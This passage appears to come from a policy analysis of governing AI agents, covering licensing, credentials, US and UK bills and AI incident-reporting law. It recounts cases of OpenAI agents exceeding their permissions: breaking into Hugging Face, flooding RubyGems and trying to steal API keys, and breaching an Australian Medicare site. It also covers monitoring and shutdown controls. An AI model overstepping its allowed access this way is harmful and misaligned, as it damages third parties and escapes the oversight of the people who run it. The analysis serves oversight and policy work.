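Warnings can also get lost even when the owner has good reason to want them. AI News describes an OpenAI system that reviewed tens of millions of records of its internal coding agents' work and flagged misaligned behaviour within 30 minutes. The system found every incident that staff had reported, and others, but this comparison can't reveal incidents that both the staff and the system missed.

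OpenAI's monitoring did much worse in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI didn't learn of the breach until a week later. OpenAI said Hugging Face had already detected and contained the intrusion by then.

OpenAI had earlier signs of trouble. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent posting on an improvised message board and agents gaining internet access that the company had not allowed, but the leaders who handled the July response did not learn how significant this was. On June 27, according to CyberScoop, a monitoring tool flagged agents that were compromising an internal service, but the run continued until the service failed on July 4. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.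 These accounts describe poor communication and slow decisions, not a deliberate choice to ignore the danger.

### Who attacked RubyGems?

RubyGems is a public registry of code packages for the Ruby programming language. On May 11 and 12, 2026, someone's AI agents submitted more than 2,000 packages to it. The registry's team suspended new sign-ups for four days and removed more than 500 malicious packages. Security companies named the campaign GemStuffer but couldn't explain it, because the packages were collecting public information from British local government websites.

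Outsiders took four months to publicly name a source of the attack. On September 11, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) concluded in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* that a swarm of OpenAI's internal agents was responsible. They worked from the public packages and from conversations with the people who run the affected services, and had no access to OpenAI's records.

Their evidence varies in strength. A text detector rated the packages they checked as entirely AI-generated but, as they acknowledge, this doesn't show whose AI it was. Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their names, and 15 listed it as the author. That suggests OpenAI, but anyone could have used the same label.

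The better evidence was a resemblance to another incident, in which agents that OpenAI acknowledged as its own had left roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reports that the two sets of agents accessed 49 of the same files. The May agents mostly sought different files, but they used the same methods and the files were of a similar kind. For example, 1,397 packages mentioned a web-reading service that the wiki agents had used heavily. In the blog post *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, the programmer Willison (2026) finds this resemblance the most convincing part of the case.

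The comparison was possible only because the wiki's edit history happened to survive. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) recounts that researchers had to use it to rebuild the wiki's deleted pages. They published the result only a week before the RubyGems report. In May, the registry's staff had no such record to compare with the packages.

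OpenAI then confirmed that the agents were its own and described them as using RubyGems "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". Its statement appears in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*, a news report by Bueno Rebolledo, Thomas and Dey.

Kitts and colleagues also found that the agents had tried to steal users' API keys, the credentials that let software act on an account. Even after the confirmation, the researchers don't know whether any attempt succeeded, or why the agents chose this approach, because the agents' reasoning is in OpenAI's internal records. The company's statement doesn't mention the keys.

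The researchers understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told the registry it was responsible for the attack. If so, according to Willison, either OpenAI still couldn't find the attack in its own logs after the later incidents, or it knew and chose not to contact RubyGems. An outsider can't tell whether the failure was in monitoring or disclosure.

Inside access makes such questions easier to investigate. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI agreed to let three outside researchers work on its premises for a total of six days. Redwood Research (2026), a safety research organisation whose chief scientist was one of the three, says their aim was to form an independent understanding of what the models had done.

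### What monitoring cannot supply

The RubyGems team's monitoring showed a flood of packages, which gave the team reason to act within its own system. But the records that could explain the attack belonged to OpenAI, and the team had no power to make OpenAI search its logs or even answer. Better software at the registry would not have given the team access to those records.

A marketplace can solve part of the problem by contract. It can admit only firms that agree to share monitoring data, combine the data into a view of the whole market, and suspend firms that break the rules. But the contract binds only firms that choose to join. Reid and colleagues note that on the open internet, no platform sits between the participants, so nobody can collect the data.

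Voluntary disclosure has limits too. After the wiki incident, OpenAI said it would publish a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that the US transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover such events.

Imposing consequences is the hardest task for a monitor. A registry can delete packages and block accounts, but it can't fine the company behind them or order it to pay for the clean-up. When RubyGems was attacked in May, the strongest measure available to it was to suspend new sign-ups, which kept out programmers who had no part in the attack for four days.

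## What could a licence or registration require, and who would hold it?

If OpenAI needed a licensing authority's permission to operate, the authority would have the power over it that RubyGems lacked. Registration is cheaper but weaker, since it only records who is responsible. Both require someone to decide who or what to license or register, which is harder for agents than for doctors or drivers because a firm can copy an agent in seconds.

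### Five things an authority could license

In the timber purchase, an authority could license the model inside the payment company's agent, the agent itself, the payment company that deploys it, the marketplace where the agents interact, or the activity of moving money.

| Licensed item | What the authority checks | When it can withdraw permission | Copies and sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous abilities and safeguards | Tests or incidents reveal a serious danger | One decision covers every copy the developer runs, but can't recall copies that others have downloaded |
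| Agent | One version, with its tools, memory and limits | The agent fails a retest or changes substantially | Each copy needs a link to the licence, and a new helper may need its own |
| Deployer | The firm's staff, controls and finances | The firm breaks its conditions | The firm answers for all of them |
| Marketplace | Admission rules, records and circuit breakers | The operator fails to enforce its rules | The operator can count and limit them, but only inside its market |
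| Activity | Whether the firm can do this task safely | The firm does it unsafely or exceeds its permission | The firm's permission covers every copy that does the task |

The agent is the hardest licence holder to define, though it may seem the natural choice. If the payment company connects its agent to a second bank, someone has to decide whether the licence still applies. If the agent then starts 50 helpers to clear a backlog, and each runs for ten minutes, no authority could test them in that time. The authority would have to forbid helpers or approve them in advance, by testing what access the parent agent gives them, how many it can start and whether they stop when it does.

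A deployer licence avoids this problem because the payment company is responsible whether it runs one agent or 5,000. But an authority that judges the firm's general competence may learn little about any particular agent. An activity licence is more focused, though it covers only activities that lawmakers have already decided to regulate, which usually include moving money but not ordering timber.

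An activity licence can also prevent some collective harms without anyone examining the agents. In the invented run on the payment company, the twelve agents withdrew 40% of their firms' balances. If the licence had required the company to hold 40% of all balances in cash, it could have paid every withdrawal, even though all the agents were reacting to the same false report. The company would have had $1.2 million less to invest.

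Licensing the marketplace makes its operator a kind of private regulator. The authority supervises one operator, which supervises thousands of agents. This suits the DeepMind proposal, which relies on certificates checked at entry, but it does not cover deals the same agents make outside the marketplace.

For agents that deal with other companies, the most workable combination is probably to license the deployer or the activity and keep a register that links each agent to the licence holder.

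### How an agent shows whom it belongs to

The cryptographic identity that Tomašev and colleagues propose would show who owns an agent. In a typical design, the agent signs its messages with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. An issuer verifies the owner, then signs a credential stating that the public key belongs to an agent that, say, the furniture maker is responsible for. The timber yard's software checks both signatures before it accepts an order. If the furniture maker loses its registration, the issuer cancels the credential and later checks fail.

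An agent with a genuine identity may still lack permission to place the order. Surapani and colleagues distinguish authentication, which establishes who is asking, from authorisation, which determines whether that party may take a particular action. They describe authority as passing from a person to the deployer, then to a coordinating agent, its sub-agents and the tools they use. In a well-designed system, each step can narrow that authority but never widen it.

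For example, a manager might allow the purchasing agent to spend $10,000 on timber by Friday. The agent gives a helper a signed permission to spend up to $2,000 at one yard before noon. The helper attaches both permissions to its order, so the payment company can see that an order for $1,800 falls within them. If a malicious message tricks the helper into ordering $6,000 of timber, the payment company can refuse the order even though the helper's identity is genuine.

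This check can still miss overspending. If the agent gives ten helpers $2,000 each, every order passes and the total can reach $20,000, twice what the manager allowed. Someone has to keep a running total, which is difficult when the helpers buy from different firms. Surapani and colleagues list two main gaps in the field. One is "aggregation bounds", or limits on what separately permitted steps can add up to, and the other is enforcing limits at the moment an agent acts.

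Monitoring depends on knowing who owns each agent, because one owner can run many, as on Moltbook. If a payment service let each agent withdraw $5,000 a day, someone with 88 agents could withdraw $440,000 a day. The service can apply the limit to the owner only if it knows which agents have the same owner. Sanctions also depend on this knowledge, because a banned owner can return with a new agent unless every credential requires proof of legal identity.

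A signed credential would have been hard to fake, unlike the "oai" label on the RubyGems packages. It could have identified OpenAI in May instead of September if the registry had required one. Agents that are breaking the rules may not present their credentials, so the system works only where services refuse agents that don't present them. Even then, a hijacked agent can sign with its genuine key.

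### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

The most detailed legislative text on registering agents is the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a June 2026 draft from Senator Mark Warner's office. It is mainly a competition and consumer protection measure. Online platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers would have to let people use agents to shop, post and manage their accounts.

In exchange, an agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, before the agent used a platform's interface. A provider would register only once, even if it ran a million copies of the agent. The FTC could let providers vouch for their own compliance, and the FTC or a certification body would then have up to 180 days to evaluate each registration.

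The draft does not specify whether the agent could operate during those 180 days. Allowing it to operate might let a dangerous agent run for almost six months with only its provider's assurances, while forbidding it might make a start-up wait that long for its first customer.

The FTC would write regulations and could set the terms for registration. It could also recognise independent certification bodies, which would publish standards at least as strict as the duties in the law and check periodically that agents met them. Certified agents would be presumed to comply unless evidence showed otherwise. No certification body could belong to a single provider or large platform, or get most of its revenue from one. But a body with three clients that each supplied a third of its income would meet this requirement, even though it would depend heavily on each of them.

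The agent would owe most of its duties to its user. It would have to protect the user's data, avoid foreseeable harm to the user, act with ordinary care and record its actions in real time. It could pass the user's authority to another company's agent only with the user's specific permission, and that agent would have the same duties. This rule appears not to cover helpers that the provider runs itself.

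Duties of this kind would do little to prevent collective harm. In the run on the payment company, each agent protected its own user's money, as the draft requires. Users could see the records on request but could also have them deleted, which might leave nothing for an investigator acting on someone else's behalf.

The FTC could deregister a provider if the provider or its agents violated the duties. When setting a fine, the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation, so a fault in a popular agent could be very expensive. A platform could refuse an agent that failed the platform's published security standards, but it would have to report the refusal and give the provider time (provisionally 14 days) to fix the problem. The platform could keep the agent out in the meantime, and the provider could appeal to the FTC.

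Warner introduced the bill on July 21 as S. 5051, and it is before the Senate commerce committee. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a US law firm, points out that the bill doesn't address agents that control a user's browser and appear to the platform as the user. Using such an agent could be an easy way around registration. The firm also notes that the bill doesn't settle who bears the loss when a properly identified agent does something its user never authorised.

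### Is the Stop Rogue AI Act a driver's license?

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September 2026. For most AI agents, the bill would not require a test, make it an offence to operate without a licence, or allow a licence to be taken away. It would therefore lack these features of a state driver's license, although Gottheimer told IANS, an Indian news agency, that it "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country".

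The bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, write standards for organisations that have agents on their networks. According to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Congressman Josh Gottheimer's office, the standards would cover keeping an inventory of agents, verifying who built and operates each one, monitoring them in real time and cutting off their access. Sabin (2026), in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, reports that NIST would have a year to write the standards. They would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them.

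A hospital that followed the standards could remove an agent from its own network, but the same agent could keep working at another hospital. Gottheimer compares the bill to a driver's license, but each hospital would decide for itself which agents to admit. His other comparison, to a license plate, is closer because the standards would include verifiable identity. However, police can trace a plate because the state keeps a register of owners, and his office's summary of the bill mentions no such register.

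Badges would still help, because organisations can't monitor agents they haven't found, and Gottheimer's office says most have no reliable way to know how many unauthorised agents are running in their systems. For federal contractors, the standards would also work partly like a licence, because a contractor that didn't meet them could lose its contract.

### Emergency powers over models

Two other US proposals would let the government step in against a dangerous model. Unlike a licensing system, they would not require the government to approve every release.

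In October 2026, Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill among lawmakers. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model's release or use, with a judge's approval, if there was an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage.

The FRONTIER Act is further along, having gone to House committees on July 23 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It would let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. It would also license the independent organisations that assess the largest developers. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

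Neither power suits the ordinary failures of a network. The withdrawals in the invented run came to $4.8 million, so it would take more than 200 such runs to reach Anthropic's threshold for damage. Suspending a model would also stop every harmless agent that uses it.

These US bills lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its current term ends on January 3, 2027.

### When does an agent need the FCA's permission?

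The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, already licenses activities. Its guidance of November 24, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), explains what the FCA expects from firms that want to offer agents in financial services. The guidance applies existing law to whatever the agent does and creates no new licence. A company can't avoid the law by calling itself a technology provider. According to The Paypers, the activities that may need authorisation include payment services, financial promotions, credit broking and financial advice.

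Meta launched its personal agent Muse in the UK the same week. Cyprus Mail's *UK financial watchdog warns tech firms over AI agents offering financial services* (2026) reports that the UK version can renew car insurance, chase refunds and shop online. Unlike the US version, it can't see bank balances or use them to give personalised financial guidance. Meta wants to connect Muse to UK banks, but only after it has spoken to regulators and obtained any licences it needs. The rules therefore limit what the agent can do without requiring a licence for the agent itself.

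An update can bring a product under the rules. The Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that explains household spending and later starts to recommend loans, which may count as credit broking. It suggests reassessing an agent when it gains access to new data, can take a new kind of action or needs less human approval.

The guidance also matters to firms that receive instructions from other people's agents. They should work out how to tell when they are dealing with an agent, what its user has consented to, and whether to accept payments it orders. Credentials could help answer these questions. The FCA plans to work with industry and AI developers on a framework for agent identity and delegated authority, according to The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

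Firms that break the rules face fines and prosecution, and the FCA can ban individuals from regulated work, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* notes. A regulated firm can't pass its responsibility to the supplier of its agent.

Tools that give only general financial information remain outside regulation. The FCA's Nikhil Rathi told a parliamentary committee in October that this boundary may eventually have to move, but that the decision wasn't the FCA's alone. Authorising firms one by one also does not solve the problem of correlated decisions.

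### Monitoring duties as licence conditions

A licence, unlike a marketplace's contract, could impose monitoring duties on every firm required to hold it. It could also give a firm a reason to act on its own monitor's warnings when the firm profits from the harm. Stock market rules already require brokers to control automated orders.

A licence or registration could require a firm to keep tamper-evident logs of messages, tool calls and handoffs for a fixed period, with fingerprints of the entries stored outside the firm. To test this, an inspector might choose ten past transactions and ask the firm to reconstruct each within a day.

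Another requirement could be a shutdown procedure that the firm tests regularly. In a drill, staff would start an agent with several helpers, order it to stop, and measure how long the last helper kept working. The procedure should also cover what happens to deals in progress, which The Legal 500 advises firms to settle in their contracts with agent suppliers. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a bill that would require top AI firms to build the means to shut down, slow or suspend their powerful systems. A drill would show whether these controls also stopped work that agents had passed on.

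The licence could also require a named contact who can be reached at any hour and has the authority to stop the agent. The agent's credential would include the contact's details. If the agents that flooded RubyGems had carried such credentials, the registry's staff could have called someone at OpenAI before suspending sign-ups for everyone.

Licence or registration conditions have to keep up with changes to the product. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports the regulator's view that agentic systems need continuous assurance, so a check at launch would not be enough. Meta has agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting arrangement with the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, as Muse develops. A licence condition would make such an arrangement compulsory.

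An authority also needs penalties short of withdrawing the licence. Closing a large payment company could leave thousands of customers unable to pay their bills, so the threat may not be credible. The authority could more easily lower the company's transaction limit until it passes a shutdown drill.

### Limits on concentrated agent power

Tomašev and colleagues propose limits on the computing power and market power of a group of agents, and a licence could also enforce those limits. A group that reached general ability unnoticed would be harder to stop if it also held much of a market's resources.

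Such a limit requires a definition of a group. Suppose no owner's agents may use more than 10% of a market's computing power. Someone who controls five companies could use 50% unless the register also recorded who controls each company. The twelve furniture makers' agents would pass any ownership test because they belong to unrelated firms, yet they acted as a group when they withdrew their money.

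A limit on the share of agents using any one model might catch some of these cases, but it would push firms towards models that suit them less. It might also achieve little if models from different providers behave alike, as Ross and colleagues' results suggest they may.

Warner's bill aims to prevent concentration differently, by requiring a large platform that offers its own agent to give competing agents functionally equivalent access. This would make it harder for the platform to favour its own agent, but a popular independent agent could still become dominant.

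### Small firms, lone users and slow approval

Licensing could itself increase concentration, because its costs take a larger share of a small firm's revenue. If certification cost $200,000, that would be 20% of annual revenue for a firm that earns $1 million a year, and 0.02% for one that earns $1 billion.

One reply is to exempt smaller companies or ask less of them. The FRONTIER Act bases its requirements on a developer's size, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office. Quartz (2026) reports that a framework Anthropic published in June would cover only companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending, and only models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations of AI training.

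These thresholds make sense for developers, since the most powerful models are expensive to build, but less sense for deployers, because a small firm can run thousands of agents on a rented model. Requirements for deployers would be better based on what their agents can do, such as how much money they can move.

The rules are harder to enforce against individuals. Warner's draft treats someone who runs an agent only for personal use as a provider, so a hobbyist would have to register too. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make enforcement harder still, because authorities cannot recall the copies and developers cannot switch them off.

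A partial answer is for businesses to check credentials whenever an agent needs something from them, such as a payment or a place in a market. A payment company can refuse an unregistered agent, whatever model it uses. To do the same, RubyGems would have had to demand credentials from every new contributor, including human programmers, because an agent can pretend to be a person.

Approval may also take longer than a version of the product lasts. If a firm released a new version every month without waiting for approval, and each needed a 180-day review, six reviews would be under way at any time, five of them for versions the firm had already replaced. Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) promises a system "swift enough to approve innovative user services". Letting providers vouch for themselves would speed up approval but postpone the real check. Reviewing the deployer once and requiring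 notice of major changes seems a better compromise, although it would rely on firms to judge honestly which changes were major.

Registration can also make people trust an agent too much. Warner's office describes the planned list as a registry of "trusted, secure AI agents", even though a provider might get onto it by vouching for itself. A certificate based on tests of one agent could mislead people similarly. It would be less misleading if it listed the version that reviewers tested, the attacks they tried and the other agents that took part in the tests.

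Verifiers can also be careless, or too eager to please the firms that pay them. Fathom, which supports the FRONTIER Act, stresses that the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved unreliable in practice. To use that power, the government would have to find out that a system the verifier had approved later caused harm.

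## What should be reported, to whom and how quickly?

An authority often learns that an AI system has caused harm only because someone reports it. In September 2026, the Australian government found out from an email that an OpenAI agent had hacked one of its health websites in June.

### The Medicare breach

On June 19, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website that Services Australia runs for the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes these events using emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

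| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| September 11 | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| September 15 | Agency staff confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| About September 19 | The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |

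Baseline safety failed on June 19, when nothing stopped the agent from taking data it had no right to. OpenAI's monitoring didn't find the breach until almost two months later, in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. Services Australia also seems to have missed it, since its staff began by checking whether the flaw described in the email was real.

The next delay was in reporting. OpenAI had its internal record for 29 days before it wrote to the agency, and the government then took another nine days to pass the report to the Prime Minister's office. OpenAI had emailed an address for cybersecurity tips from the public and described a "security vulnerability", so the agency's technicians treated the matter as a flaw to check and fix.

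If Australian law had required notice within 72 hours of discovery, OpenAI would have had to give it by August 15, 26 days earlier than it did but still 57 days after the breach. A deadline that runs from discovery can't make up for slow monitoring. It may even encourage it, because a company that never searches its logs won't trigger the deadline.

The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor. But the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password, and until September an attacker could presumably have found it too.

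### What Australia has decided so far

Australia has not yet made AI incident reporting compulsory. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a rapid review of the breach. PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, released on September 24, asked for advice on "reporting obligations, thresholds, pathways, and systems", and on what AI firms should have to tell the government during an incident.

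On November 10, the government published and accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, but it did not publish the findings. The recommendation on reporting, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", so by accepting it the government committed only to considering such reporting.

The same day, ministers announced a planned law that would require companies with the most advanced models to notify the government of incidents "rapidly" and meet five other duties. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that a new regulator would enforce the duties with "significant penalties". The government also accepted a recommendation to consider changes to the criminal law.

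CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* describes a duty to report "immediately" when models go rogue, but the Australian government does not plan to introduce the legislation until 2027. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman, notes that the announcement included no draft bill or start date and did not define "incident" or "rapidly".

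A parliamentary committee has since included clear reporting deadlines among the 46 recommendations in its final report, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the committee the company would support mandatory reporting.

The planned duties would fall on the developers of the most advanced models. In the timber purchase, the furniture maker, the timber yard and the payment company would not have to report anything, because they are all deployers.

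### The duties that already exist

The European Union, California and New York have each passed laws on reporting AI incidents, but two of the main duties have not taken effect yet.

| Law | What triggers a report | First deadline | Recipient | In force on December 5, 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk system leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 2 to 15 days | National market surveillance authority | No |
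| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office | Yes |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Attackers exploit a flaw in a digital product, or a severe incident affects its security | 24 hours | The EU cybersecurity agency and a national response team | Yes |
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises such a risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services | Yes |
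| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, in terms close to California's | 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator | No, from January 1, 2027 |

Article 73 covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, explains that the provider has to notify the national authority. Jones Walker (2025), another law firm, notes that the deadline depends on the incident's type and severity. A provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for most other cases.

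The duty was set to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed it. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, it will now apply from December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from August 2, 2028 for those covered by product safety law.

Article 55 has applied since August 2025 to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations poses such a risk. The article requires reporting "without undue delay", and a voluntary Code of Practice adds specific deadlines. A company that signs the Code promises a first report within two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It also promises updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within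 60 days of resolving it.

SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its definition of a reportable incident leaves out most ordinary misbehaviour by agents. On the known facts, the Medicare breach would not have qualified. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in losses. No account suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI in a way that raised the risk of such a catastrophe.

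The Cyber Resilience Act sets the shortest deadline, with a first notification due within 24 hours. According to guidance summarised in Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the 24 hours begin when a manufacturer has made an initial assessment and is reasonably certain that someone is exploiting a flaw or that a severe incident has occurred. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and the final report on a severe incident is due a month after that. Reporting in stages lets a firm warn others before it understands the cause. But the law covers the security of products, so it wouldn't apply to a misunderstanding between two agents that both work as designed.

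Britain has no general duty to report AI incidents. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in the country's rules.

All four AI duties in the table require reports to a public authority. As written, none clearly requires a developer whose agent attacks an organisation to notify that organisation. The Cyber Resilience Act does require manufacturers to inform affected users. A similar rule for agents would have helped RubyGems, whose staff needed to know in May whose agents were flooding the registry. A report to an authority in Brussels or Sacramento would have helped them only if the authority had passed it on.

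### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face break-in?

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI published a technical account and sent a serious incident report to the European Commission. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the AI Act required the report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that it did, but warns that the Act may not cover future incidents.

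The Act's text gives some support to both. It defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, disrupted infrastructure or serious harm to property. A break-in that the victim contains quickly may have none of them. The Code of Practice does list serious cybersecurity breaches, and OpenAI has signed it, but a voluntary code can't widen the definition in the law. The Act also exempts research and testing on a model before its release. That exemption might apply if the model involved had not been released, although it is hard to see why an agent that attacks another company's servers during a test should be exempt.

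Doubt about whether the law requires a report matters in practice, because a developer that reports voluntarily can choose what to include and when to send it, and a competitor that stays silent may face no penalty. OpenAI also knew that the break-in was already public, which made silence less attractive. Developers have less incentive to report incidents that no outsider has noticed.

Less harmful misbehaviour is more clearly outside the rules. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) places the posts that OpenAI's agents left on a German wiki below the Act's threshold. Those posts later helped to link OpenAI to the RubyGems attack, so reporting them could have helped to explain that more serious incident.

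### One system, one event

The EU rules fit networks of agents even less well. In September 2025, the European Commission published draft guidelines on Article 73, with a reporting template, and invited comments on them (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025). In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (January 2026), Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz argued that the draft assumes one system causes an incident in a single event.

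Fernández Ashman and colleagues use the effect of pricing software on German petrol prices as an example of harm without a single cause. For harm without a single event, they cite a cyberattack that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The attacker split the work into small tasks that looked innocent, and Anthropic's model carried them out without access to the whole plan. Fernández Ashman and colleagues argue that no single task would have been clearly reportable under the draft.

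They want the guidelines to cover harm from interactions between systems and harm that builds up over many events. They also want a confidential channel for whistleblowers, researchers and the public, because the firms involved may not know about the harm or may not want to reveal it. California's SB 53 already provides part of this by letting members of the public report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services.

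The argument is right about how the draft describes causation, but better guidelines would solve only part of the problem, because they can explain the law but not add to it. Pricing software for petrol stations is not normally a high-risk system under the Act, so Article 73 would not apply to the German case however the Commission described causation. For the same reason, it would not apply to the timber purchase or the run on the payment company.

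The guidelines would matter more for credit decisions about individuals, which the Act does class as high-risk. In the Santander simulation, every component passed its local check even though the lender as a whole discriminated. If a real lender had bought such components from ten suppliers, each supplier could truthfully say that its product had worked as specified, and might conclude that it had no incident to report.

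The Act could be read more broadly. It defines a serious incident as one that a system "directly or indirectly" leads to, and a provider must report once a causal link is reasonably likely. The final guidelines could state that contributing to a joint outcome counts as a causal link, and that a provider must report even if its system was one of many causes. Latvijas Banka's page already includes the postponed dates but still describes the guidelines as a draft, so the Commission may have time to add this.

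### What a joint report should contain

A report on one faulty system can describe the fault and the harm. A report on a network also has to describe what passed between the agents. The Code of Practice already asks for the chain of events and for any related pattern of near misses, but it expects them from a single model provider. For the timber purchase, a fuller report might look like this:

| Item | Example entry |
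|---|---|
| Agents and owners | Three agents, each with its firm's registration number and a contact |
| Models and versions | The furniture maker and the payment company use the same model, and the timber yard uses another |
| Order of interactions | Quote requested, quote accepted, order marked "authorised", payment released |
| Meaning of key terms | "Authorised" meant "within budget" to one agent and "pay now" to another |
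| Harm | $8,000 paid without approval and not returned |
| Near misses | Four earlier orders paid before a manager signed, all of which the manager later approved |
| Action taken | The payment agent now waits for a signature |

The near misses may be the most useful entry. Nobody lost money on those four orders, so none of the firms would have thought them worth reporting. Together they show that the fault was in the shared form, not in the particular order that went wrong.

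The entry on key terms is also easy to leave out because no single firm can complete it. Each firm knows how its own agent interpreted a term, but firms would have to compare answers to see whether their agents interpreted it differently.

### How to join reports from several firms

An authority might count three incidents if three firms each report the same payment, but if only one reports it, the authority misses what the other two know. A simple solution is for the first firm to open a case and send the case number to every firm whose agents took part. Each firm then files its part of the report under that number.

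The authority has to put the events in order, but the firms' clocks may disagree. If the payment company's clock runs 40 seconds slow, its log might show the payment at 10:02:10 while the furniture maker's log shows the order at 10:02:30, so the payment appears to come before the order. Message fingerprints can correct this. If the payment company's log entry includes the order's fingerprint, the company must have received the order before it wrote the entry, whatever the clocks showed.

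The same fingerprints let the authority match two logs without reading them. The furniture maker lists the fingerprints of the messages it sent, the payment company lists those it received, and any fingerprint that appears on only one list marks a lost or missing message. Someone could guess the content of a short, predictable message by calculating the fingerprints of likely versions, so the agents should add a random number to each message before fingerprinting it.

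Matching doesn't help if the firms don't know they were in the same incident. In the run on the payment company, only that company could see all twelve withdrawals. Whoever suffers or observes the combined effect should therefore have a duty to open a case, and the authority needs the power to ask the other firms for their records.

Those records could reveal a shared cause, but only if the authority knows how widely each model is used. If nine of the twelve agents ran on the same model, and three-quarters of all furniture makers use that model, then nine is the number one would expect even if the model were not at fault. To make this comparison, the authority would need a register of which models agents run on, or at least a survey.

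Several authorities may also want the same report. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that organisations operating across the EU may have to report a cyber incident multiple times, because one of the main security laws has no single point of contact. The EU is working on common templates. The Cyber Resilience Act goes further, with a single platform that sends each notice to the EU agency and the national team at once. A similar platform for agent incidents could have sent OpenAI's September email to the AI Safety Institute the same day.

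### How many reports are too many?

Low thresholds produce more reports than anyone can read. If 500 firms each ran a monitor like the one in the earlier example and forwarded all of its roughly 1,009 daily alerts, the authority would receive about 184 million a year, nearly all of them false.

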